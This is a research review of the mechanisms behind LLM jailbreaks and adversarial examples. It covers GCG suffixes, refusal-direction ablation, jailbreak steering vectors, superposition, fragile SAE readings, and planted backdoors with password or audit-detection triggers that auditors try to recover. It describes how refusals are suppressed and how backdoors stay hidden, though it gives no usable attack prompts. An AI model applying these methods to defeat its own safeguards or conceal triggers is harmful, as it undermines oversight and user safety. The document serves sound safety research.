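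Each search ran for 200 steps on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, and the resulting suffixes were tested on new harmful requests. One measure counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and another counts only answers that the HarmBench classifier labels harmful.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% |
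| Suppress refusal at one layer and one position | 84% | 4% |
| Suppress it at one layer, all positions | 81% | 1% |
| Suppress it at all layers, one position | 76% | 0% |
| Suppress it at all layers and all positions | 91% | 1% |
| Remove the refusal direction directly | 98% | 62% |

Suppressing the refusal direction everywhere did best on the first measure. Cakar and colleagues take this to suggest that refusal is distributed across the model rather than located at a single site. They say another possible reason is that a goal covering more of the model gives the search a richer gradient to follow. The success rate doesn't show whether a search failed because the hypothesis behind it was wrong or because the optimization was hard.

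The other rows of the table make it harder to accept that refusal is spread over many layers. If it were, covering all the layers at one position should have worked better than covering a single layer there, but it worked worse, and no better than ordinary GCG. Covering all the positions in one layer was also slightly worse than covering one position. Results improved only when the attack covered all the layers at all the positions. The attack also used the refusal direction from layer 14 in every layer, although the model may represent refusal differently elsewhere.

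The more serious problem is that these attacks rarely produced harmful answers. Even without a suffix, 39% of the answers contained no stock refusal phrase, but none of them were harmful. With the suffix aimed everywhere, 91% of the answers contained no such phrase, but only 1% were harmful, fewer than with the suffix aimed at a single place. A second classifier reversed that order, rating 9% of answers harmful with the suffix aimed everywhere and 6% with the one aimed at a single place. With one suffix per objective and so few harmful answers, these differences are too small to show where refusal is encoded.

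The idea behind the experiment is still good, but researchers could test this hypothesis more directly. They could remove the refusal direction at one layer and position, then at more and more layers and positions, and see when the model stops refusing. That comparison doesn't depend on how well a search for text goes.

### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

Using the jailbreak vectors mentioned earlier, Ball and colleagues found evidence that different jailbreaks disable refusal in the same way. If all jailbreaks do, a developer could concentrate on protecting one mechanism. Their full study covers 26 types of jailbreak and seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well enough, they took the difference in means between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it.

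In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, all the vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Subtracting each vector from the activations during previously successful jailbreaks, most of which were of other types, reduced average success from 100% to less than 18% for every vector in every model, and often to zero. Subtracting a random vector of the same length reduced it only to between 57% and 85%. Even a vector made from unreadable GCG suffixes stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary prose.

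This shows that one intervention can stop many kinds of jailbreak, but it's weaker evidence that the jailbreaks work alike. Most of the vectors pointed away from the model's harmfulness vector, the difference in means between harmful and harmless questions. Subtracting one of them therefore pushes the model towards treating the prompt as harmful, and a strong enough push might restore refusals no matter how the jailbreak prevented them.

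One of Ball and colleagues' tests suggests that this accounts for much of the effect. When they removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors before steering, average jailbreak success in six of the models was between 30% and 58%, far higher than with the complete vectors but still lower than with random ones. In the seventh model, MPT 7B, removing the direction made little difference. So the vectors share something besides harmfulness, though it isn't clear what. The steering also did some general damage. Qwen, where the vectors stopped almost every jailbreak, lost 16 percentage points on a test of general knowledge.

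Ball and colleagues also measured how much each jailbreak reduced the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's message. Successful jailbreaks reduced it in most models, but the size of the reduction didn't match their success rates. The two types that reduced it most were not the most successful, and one hand-written jailbreak succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen with a fairly small reduction. They conclude that suppressing this signal is a central mechanism but not the only one.

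In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whether an attempt would succeed. On methods included in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time in all five open models, and more than 80% in three. When they left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. They infer that different jailbreaks use different features of the prompt.

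The failure to transfer may have another cause. Success rates varied widely between methods, and on one model the median was 26% while the best was above 90%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar methods just by identifying the method, which wouldn't help with a new one even if all of them disabled refusal in the same way. To rule this out, the researchers could train a probe on the successes and failures of a single method and test it on another.

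Kirch and colleagues also argue that the relevant features are nonlinear, which means that no single direction captures them. Probes with a hidden layer were only modestly better than linear ones at predicting success, but much better at changing the model's behaviour, both for causing harmful answers and for preventing them. Some of this advantage may come from a more flexible intervention, since the linear version added the same vector to every activation, while the nonlinear version adjusted each activation separately in several small steps. The researchers say that universal features could exist which their probes can't detect.

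### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model may represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its tendency to refuse, which would help explain these results. Zhao, Huang and colleagues investigated this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token. They focused mainly on harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

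When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction were close to those for other harmful instructions, but at the last template token they were closer to those for accepted instructions. Harmless instructions that it refused looked like other harmless instructions at the first position and more like refused ones at the second. This suggests that activations at the end of the instruction mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the last template token mostly reflect whether the model will refuse.

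Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless instruction. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally did not.

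A reader of their post on the forum LessWrong asked whether "No" counts as a refusal here, since the model is answering the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may just make refusal words more likely, and that without the forced choice the model would sometimes decline to answer. The result for the refusal direction is therefore ambiguous, because steering might have left the model's assessment unchanged, or it might have favoured "No" because that word often begins a refusal. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because steering produced an answer that sounds like agreement.

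Other researchers report the same separation in *HARC* (2026), where the two directions diverge in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The separation may also explain a disagreement that Arditi and colleagues noted. They found that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, whereas Zou, Phan and others had found in *Representation Engineering* that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if the first paper measured refusal and the second measured harmfulness.

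Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppressed a model's refusal signal, but some left its harmfulness signal strong. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to work even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

### What stays active during a jailbreak

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for the attention heads behind this pattern in two Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They worked backwards through the weights from the refusal direction in a middle layer to estimate how much each head contributes to it. They then compared the heads on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks of the refused requests. The jailbreaks included GCG suffixes, prompts written by other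 models, and long prompts filled with examples.

About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly in the first few layers, responded to harmful requests but were suppressed during jailbreaks. Another 17 in one model and 19 in the other, mostly in layers 5 to 12, responded more strongly during jailbreaks. When Yin and colleagues artificially suppressed eight of the early heads, both models complied with more than 80% of plain requests that they normally refused. When they suppressed random heads instead, the models complied with only about 4% and 10%. Yin and colleagues say that suppressing the early heads is sufficient to prevent refusal, but that real attacks might also work in other ways.

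They then measured how much different parts of the prompt affected the heads. The words of the harmful request affected both groups of heads about equally. The text the attack added suppressed the early heads and activated the later ones. So part of what survives a jailbreak may be a response to the added text rather than a lasting representation of the original request. This doesn't matter much for detecting attacks, but it does matter for the claim that the model still recognizes the request as harmful.

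Middle-layer activity survives jailbreaks only in part. On average, it was 44% lower during jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests in Llama 2, and 28% lower in Llama 3. Switching off the later heads reduced the remaining activity by only 18% and 14%, so most of it must come from other components.

These results help settle part of the dispute over a common mechanism. Any successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so we would expect the refusal signal to be weak just before the answer. The claim of a common mechanism is interesting only if jailbreaks also share the steps that weaken the signal, and the evidence here suggests that these steps differ. GCG suffixes draw attention away from the request. The jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku kept the model from putting together the weapon's name until the name was already written. Other attacks leave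 the harmfulness signal strong. A defence that strengthens refusal just before the answer could work against all of these attacks, which would explain why Ball and colleagues' vectors transfer so well.

### Reading an unreadable suffix

None of this shows what a suffix represents to the model, if anything. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, studied this question using a large collection of concept vectors. They had language models write about two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, and computed a vector for each pair as a difference in means. They preferred this method to sparse autoencoders, citing growing evidence that autoencoders fail to find a model's true features.

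They then added GCG-style suffixes to harmful requests and recorded which concepts changed most at the last token before the answer. In all the models they tested, the activations moved towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming a reward system. In Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest changes was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which the suffixes somewhat resemble.

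But the model predicts the first word of its answer from this position, so a shift towards generating harmful content may only mean that the model is about to generate it. In that case, the vectors describe the result of the attack and not how it works. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a high reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction. With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, some of the top few will probably look meaningful by chance.

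They tested whether the shifted concepts matter by steering against them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Qwen3's answers fell from 0.53 to 0.08, while steering along random directions lowered it only to 0.38. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.34 to 0.20, and random directions had almost no effect. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase. The concept vectors therefore capture something the attack depends on, though steering against "generating harmful content" could reduce harmful answers regardless of what the suffix had done.

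### Small models and one kind of attack

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the correlation between dominance and universality on a small Qwen model, but ran their knockout and patching tests only on Gemma 2 2B. The results could depend on model size. Using a different search method, Cakar and colleagues got answers without a refusal phrase to 58% of requests on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 34% on the 4-billion version and none on the 12-billion version. They suggest that larger models may encode refusal in a more distributed way. The larger models might also be better trained or need a longer search.

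Better safety training makes successful jailbreaks rarer, which makes them harder to study. Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attack prompts and ended up with 378 usable pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. Conclusions about why jailbreaks work on a well-defended model therefore rest on a small number of successful attacks, which may not be typical.

Relying on GCG introduces its own bias. GCG rewards only the first words of the answer, so its suffixes naturally act on the positions just before those words. Ben-Tov and colleagues connect their result with earlier research showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which would make the start of the answer an especially weak point. But a search with a different target might have found a different weakness. Hand-written jailbreaks showed less hijacking than GCG suffixes in the same tests, so hijacking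 probably explains them less well.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. These models could recognize a harmful request at many more positions, so their refusals may depend less on the template tokens. Someone with access to the weights could test this with the same knockouts.

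## Do attacks exploit features a model uses, or side effects of how it stores them?

Scherbakov and colleagues found that GCG-style suffixes move a model's activations towards concepts such as disclosing secrets. The suffix may contain something that the model treats as a sign of that concept. Or it may slightly activate many unrelated features whose directions overlap with the concept's enough to add up.

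If an attack exploits a feature the model uses, it reveals a pattern that researchers can also look for in ordinary inputs. If it exploits a side effect of storage, it reveals only how the model has packed together concepts that may be unrelated. Researchers have debated this question since 2019, mostly for image classifiers, by asking whether adversarial examples are "features" or "bugs".

### The case for features

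An adversarial example for an image classifier is usually a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes alter patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right label.

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function f that assigns a number to an image, whether or not a model has a direction for it. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over images x is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. If the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2, and the feature is now correlated with the wrong class. They call such a feature useful but non-robust.

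Their main experiment tests whether attacks contain features of this kind:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Take each training photograph, say of a bird, and pick a class at random, say "cat".
3. Change the photograph very slightly, until the classifier labels it "cat".
4. Save it with the label "cat", although a person still sees a bird.
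5. Train a new classifier on these photographs and labels alone, then test it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

Most of the labels in this training set look wrong to a person, but the new classifier still labeled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection, accuracy reached 87.9%. The classifier apparently learned something from the small changes that is also true of real cats.

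Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, offered a less surprising explanation for part of this, which is that the changes might contain faint traces of features people can see. Goh found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues had also run a stricter version, in which all images of the same class got the same wrong label. If every bird is labelled "cat" in training, a classifier that relies on visible features will call every unaltered bird a cat. The new classifier still labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 64.4% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. It is hard to see how faint traces of a cat could outweigh a clearly visible bird so often.

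This account also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled photographs. The types that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original classifier.

### The case for bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks contain no such features. Nakkiran changed the goal of the search so that the altered photograph had to fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still gave the right answer. A pattern typical of cats should affect all eleven networks, so the search has to avoid it.

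Nakkiran then repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with an ordinary attack and with the new one. Each photograph got the label of the next class in the list, so "bird" became "cat".

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on relabelled photographs, a classifier gives the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
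| The same classifier gives the next label in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The classifier trained on Nakkiran's attacks mostly labeled birds as cats, as we would expect if it had learned from the visible birds and not from the small changes to the images.

Nakkiran also designed a task that has no hidden patterns to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple rule can separate the two classes even after large changes to the pixels. A network trained on this task was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had trained long enough to memorize the wrong labels, tiny changes fooled it on almost every test image.

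Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, only that fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as some come from features. They added that Nakkiran's result fits their explanation of transfer, because the attacks that don't transfer are also the ones a new classifier can't learn from. Both points seem right. Nakkiran had to add a special term to the search to get pure bugs, which suggests that ordinary attacks on image classifiers usually contain at least some real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats features and bugs as separate weaknesses and proposes a way to measure how much a given attack manipulates non-robust features.

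### Why robust image models are easier to interpret

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers, makes image classifiers more robust and easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues observed that the gradients of these classifiers with respect to the pixels look more meaningful to people. Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that visualizations of the classifiers' internal features are much easier to describe.

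Ilyas and colleagues argue that a classifier learns during adversarial training not to rely on features an attacker can reverse, because relying on them increases its training loss. The remaining features survive small changes to the image, and more of them are visible to people. To test this explanation, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to construct new training photographs that contained mainly the features this network used. A classifier trained on these photographs without any attacks had good accuracy both on unaltered photographs and under attack.

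If an ordinary model relies partly on patterns that people can't see, an interpretability explanation made only of recognizable concepts must be incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which constrain explanations to look natural, including feature visualization, can hide features that the model uses. Some of the fine-grained noise that researchers remove from feature visualizations may be part of what a neuron responds to.

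### Superposition and interference

Superposition provides a different explanation for both the attacks and the interpretability of robust models. A model uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. In a space with 100 dimensions, at most 100 directions can all be at right angles to each other, so if a model stores more than 100 features there, some of their directions must overlap. When one feature is active, the model also registers a little of every feature that overlaps with it, which is called interference. Interference usually does little harm because most features are absent from any given input.

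An attacker can make it do harm. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a model that reads the strength of a feature from a dot product with the feature's direction. Let εᵢ be the overlap between the target feature and some other feature i. If an attacker changes the target by d₀ and the others by d₁, d₂ and so on, the reading of the target changes by

d₀ + ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + …

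Suppose the attack has a fixed size s, where s² = d₀² + d₁² + d₂² + … . The best attack changes each of the other features in proportion to its overlap with the target, and the reading then moves by

s · √(1 + ε₁² + ε₂² + …).

With 800 other features in 100 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.1, the same as for random directions. The square root is then √(1 + 800 × 0.01) = 3, so the best attack moves the target's reading three times as far as an attack of the same size would without overlap. If s is 0.3, the attacker changes the target itself by 0.1 and each of the other features by 0.01. The reading moves by 0.1 + 800 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.9, and eight-ninths of that comes from features unrelated to the target.

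This calculation ignores biases and nonlinearity. A network can learn a negative bias and then set everything below zero to zero, so that weak interference has no effect. The calculation also lets the attacker change each feature separately, whereas a real attacker can only change pixels or tokens.

On this account, robust models are easier to interpret because they store fewer features on top of each other, which makes a neuron more likely to respond to only one thing. So we can't use the interpretability of robust models to decide which account is right.

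### The toy model and Casper's objections

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that compresses a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct the list. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, because the network stores more features when they seldom occur together. They attacked the network by changing its inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

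Stephen Casper raised four objections in 2023. The most obvious is that the experiment shows only a correlation. A network that learns more features also gives the attacker more features to use, which might explain its vulnerability.

Casper also distrusted the measure of features per dimension, which depends on the size of the weights. In some networks, multiplying the weights by a constant raises the measure without changing any classification. A commenter replied that this network's weights can't be rescaled that way, because the network uses the same weights to compress the list and to reconstruct it. The commenter added that Elhage and colleagues also define a measure that doesn't depend on scale, and Casper accepted the clarification. His third objection was that the weights' initial size usually depends on a layer's width, and he could not find out how the researchers had set it.

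Casper considered his fourth objection the most important. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of parameters. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022. The commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in the deep networks if both kinds learn the same features with the same number of neurons. Casper answered that each layer has to carry a certain amount of information about the input, so a narrow layer must carry more of it per neuron. That is plausible, but depth could also affect robustness in other ways, so the comparison seems too indirect to be strong evidence against superposition as a cause of vulnerability.

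Casper concluded that the evidence moderately favoured the features account, while the commenter thought the toy model favoured the bugs account. Of the objections, the one about correlation most needed an experiment.

### Experiments that change superposition or robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the toy experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a more powerful attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. They then used adversarial training to make the networks less vulnerable, which also reduced superposition.

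In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they couldn't control superposition, so they compared versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes, using the error of SAEs as a stand-in for superposition. With the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately. Attacked images also activated more SAE features than clean images did. In the network's last stage, a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many, but a single-step attack activated only about 2% more.

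Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, and they could think of no other reason for the lower SAE error. The features account seems to offer another reason. If adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, which would reduce both superposition and SAE error as a by-product.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found this effect in a toy network of the same size, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the weak features never had a value above 0.2 and an attack, with a size of around 1, could easily outweigh any of them. The experiment still shows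 that the two accounts are compatible, and that superposition can fall because a network has dropped non-robust features.

Adversarial training may not always reduce the number of features in real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contrary result by Bereska and colleagues, who counted SAE features differently and found that the number can rise as robustness improves. Whether the number rises appears to depend on how hard the task is for a network of that size.

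The best answer to Casper's objection about correlation comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first released in October 2025), in which Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) changed the width of the layer before the output. This changes the amount of overlap without changing the number of classes. In their synthetic task, the input contains some evidence for each class, and the network has to pick the class with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after each attack and count only the attacks that changed the network's answer but not the right one.

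Attacks succeeded when the layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When it had one dimension per class, the network stored the classes at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks worked. The successful attacks also matched the direction that interference predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is much weaker evidence than the effect of changing the number of dimensions, because the network is linear and the gradient that guides the attack points in nearly the predicted direction anyway.

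Stevinson and colleagues also varied the correlations between the pieces of evidence. With no correlations, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one to another. Strong correlations made the arrangements almost identical, and 98% transferred. Transfer therefore doesn't show that an attack uses a real feature, because attacks that exploit overlap can also transfer very well. An attack that works on only one network, though, is probably exploiting a bug, as in Nakkiran's experiment.

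They then moved to vision transformers and looked at which classes an attack disturbs besides the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted this well when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Yet Shi and colleagues point out that these models' robustness to attack was low and roughly the same at every width. Overlap between classes at the output is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the wider models were vulnerable, although features in earlier layers might also interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

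A more direct test would be to reduce the overlap between a real model's features and see whether the model becomes harder to attack. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) takes a step towards this by fine-tuning language models to represent activations as sparse combinations of nearly orthogonal features, while preserving performance on the task. It leaves open how this affects attacks.

### Do jailbreak suffixes contain features?

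Unlike an adversarial change to a photograph, a jailbreak suffix doesn't have to be small or invisible. Researchers can still test whether it carries a feature by checking whether it has a consistent effect on requests that weren't used in the search.

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite answers to harmless requests in one of two styles, as poems or as structured lists of points. They then searched for suffixes that would produce each style on any request. Both suffixes worked on new harmless requests. When added to harmful requests, the suffix for structured answers weakened refusals in a Llama 2 chat model, but the one for poems had little or no effect. Both weakened refusals in a model with weaker safety training.

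The poem suffix is a useful control because both suffixes came from examples in which the model answered the request, so a general push to comply can't easily explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's final hidden state with the states produced by the request alone and by the suffix alone. With the poem suffix, the state remained close to that of the request, but with the structure suffix it was closer to that of the suffix, which resembles attention hijacking. But the researchers tested only the best suffix they had found for each style, so the difference could be due to those particular suffixes.

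They also ran the test in reverse, taking suffixes optimized to cause harmful answers and adding them to harmless requests. Some suffixes gave the answers a recognizable trait, such as constant repetition or content about basic programming. Others had no consistent effect that the researchers could identify.

Some jailbreak suffixes seem to carry features, but these features may not cause the jailbreak. A suffix might disrupt refusal in some other way and make answers repetitive as a side effect. Researchers could check this by removing the direction for repetition from the activations and seeing whether the jailbreak still works.

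### Fragile readings from sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use an SAE to identify the features involved in an attack, but small changes to the input can also alter which features the SAE shows as active. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted GCG to change a single token of a text so that different SAE features would become the most active. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, changing one token was usually enough to replace most of the top features, and it could also make the active features more similar to those of an unrelated text.

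The models' own activations seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained probes on them to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and in four of the 12 comparisons there was no increase. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE readings may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless researchers can remove the unreliable parts.

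A probe for one broad property can stay accurate while the activations change in many other ways. Replacing a word also changes what a text is about, at least slightly, so some of the changes in the SAE's output may have been correct. The comparison also depends on which features are most active, so a small shift can add a feature to that group or remove one.

To address part of this problem, they also had a language model replace one word with a synonym, without searching for a damaging change. This should preserve most of the meaning, but it still reduced the overlap between the lists of top features by about 30%. When they tracked individual features with the highest or lowest activations, however, the synonyms never switched any of them on or off. A strongly active feature may therefore be more reliable than the list as a whole, as long as nobody is deliberately trying to suppress it.

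Interference may partly explain this fragility. The larger SAEs in the study had about 131,000 features, far more than the models have dimensions, so many of the features' directions must overlap. A small change in the activations can then change the values of many features at once. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What can one infer from an attack?

A successful attack proves that an input can change a model's output or activate a feature, but not that the model normally uses that feature to produce the output. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the model's computation. Claims near the top require an intervention on the feature itself and a measured change in behaviour. An attack that activates a feature and also changes the answer doesn't meet this standard, because the attack's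 text may have changed the answer in some other way.

Researchers should therefore check whether the pattern also matters in ordinary inputs. The relabelled photographs passed a test of this kind, since a classifier trained on them could recognize objects in unaltered photographs. For a language model, researchers can run the test on newly written prompts that contain none of the attack's tokens.

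It isn't enough for the text to look meaningful. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns about as often in the inputs that most strongly activated random directions as in those that most strongly activated trained neurons. Similarly, a convincing SAE label can be misleading, because SAEs whose directions have barely moved from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Random directions are therefore as useful a baseline here as for steering. A probe on the model's own activations can also help confirm an important SAE reading.

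The most important check is to run the attack while removing the feature's direction from the activations. If the attack then fails, the model may have been using the feature. But superposition complicates this test too, because removing one direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. So the researcher should also try removing other directions that overlap with the same features to a similar degree. If the attack fails just as often in those runs, the chosen feature probably isn't what made it work.

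## Can attack-style search find behaviour hidden in a model?

Researchers who optimize an input can seldom check the explanation it suggests, because nobody knows for certain what the model is doing. They can create a case with a known answer by planting a backdoor in a model. They then give the model to people who don't know the trigger and count how often those people find it. The task resembles the real problem of working out what would make a deceptively aligned model start to behave badly.

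### Trojans in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used this idea to compare interpretability tools in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoors ("trojans") in an ImageNet classifier by fine-tuning it on data that included a few altered or relabelled pictures. Each trojan affected only about one picture in 1,500 to 3,000, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

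| Type of trojan | Trigger | Pictures with the trigger that got the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small image pasted into the picture, such as a smiley | 92% to 98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole picture, such as jelly beans | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An everyday object in the photograph, such as a fork | 31% to 43% |

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods, which score how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's decision. The test was generous because each method received pictures that already contained a patch and only had to score the pixels inside it highly. The baseline was a simple edge detector, which looks for sharp boundaries and uses no information about the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of a picture and records how the output changes, consistently beat the baseline. Casper described a more basic problem in his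 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023). Attribution methods explain particular inputs, so they can help find a fault only when someone already has an input that shows it, and that person could just examine the input.

Synthesis tools build an input from scratch and don't need an example of the fault. Casper and colleagues tested two new tools and seven existing ones, including several kinds of feature visualization and attack methods. Each tool produced 100 images for each trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best achieved the tool's objective. They showed these to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

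No single tool helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none revealed the style trojans. The best tools were mainly attack methods that use an image generator, which makes the attacks look more like recognizable things. SNAFUE, one of the new tools, did about as well. It makes synthetic attacks, then searches a large collection of ordinary pictures for ones that affect the network similarly. Visualizing internal neurons associated with the planted label worked less well than visualizing the output for that label. People did best when they saw the images from all nine tools, though the difference was not statistically significant.

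These scores are probably a minimum, since the people in the survey did not know how the tools worked. For the fork trojan, one tool produced something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and people chose "bowl". Casper thought the stripes, which look like the tines of a fork, would have led him to the right answer.

Filan wondered why this kind of search should find hidden behaviour. If a classifier has learned to label both dogs and a certain grinning face as "dog", a search for images it labels "dog" will most likely return a dog rather than the face. Casper agreed that synthesis tools could miss the worst hidden failures, because no search covers every possible input.

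### From images to text

Attacks can also reveal which of several image classifiers someone has tampered with. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, attack-based methods identified the compromised classifier every time the auditors had hints about the behaviour. But the paper found few comparable methods for language models, and auditing those models also required hints.

*ContextBench* measures how well searches work on language models, using 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the search has to find text that activates a particular SAE feature. In 500, it has to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different word later on. The other ten use models with planted backdoors. The benchmark scores elicitation strength (the feature's activation or the desired output's logit) and fluency (measured by cross-entropy). It compares only texts with a cross-entropy between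 3 and 9, a range chosen to match human writing.

The researchers tested two new versions of EPO, the search that balances activation against fluency. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o to propose new prompts based on the best ones so far. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a random selection of others, and has a second language model fill in the rest. Both can change several tokens at once, which helps when no single-token swap improves the prompt.

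Standard EPO's prompts activated the SAE feature more strongly than GPT-4o's in 97% of cases, even though GPT-4o had seen a description of the feature and the dataset examples that activated it most strongly. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%. EPO also beat GCG on 92% of features, whereas Cardoso and colleagues had found GCG ahead on most. The fluency limit probably explains much of the difference, because most of GCG's prompts fell outside the allowed range.

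GPT-4o did best on the stories, but it was given the target word. EPO often found a shortcut. In one story, the goal was to make the model describe a healthcare plan as "rash" instead of "sound", and EPO did this by mentioning shingles and fever in the previous sentence.

### Why passwords are hard to find

The backdoor results were much weaker. Three of the models gave wrong answers when the prompt contained a password of one, two or three tokens. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG found it in 2.5%. Neither found a longer one. Part of a password has no effect on the model, so a partly correct guess doesn't help guide the search to the rest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possible one-token passwords but 10¹⁵ three-token passwords.

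Another model gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, and neither search found a prompt that matched this trigger. EPO did slightly better on a model that responded to news headlines from after a certain date. Its prompts scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resembling such headlines, but several mentioned recent events, which would have given an investigator a useful clue.

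In models with a password that switches off refusals, the search sometimes got the target output by changing the question or the task. As Filan described, there are often easier ways to get an output than finding the trigger.

*ContextBench*'s scoring may also be too strict, because it counts a password as found only if the search recovers the original tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor, and an auditor checking whether a model is compromised could use any input that reveals the hidden behaviour.

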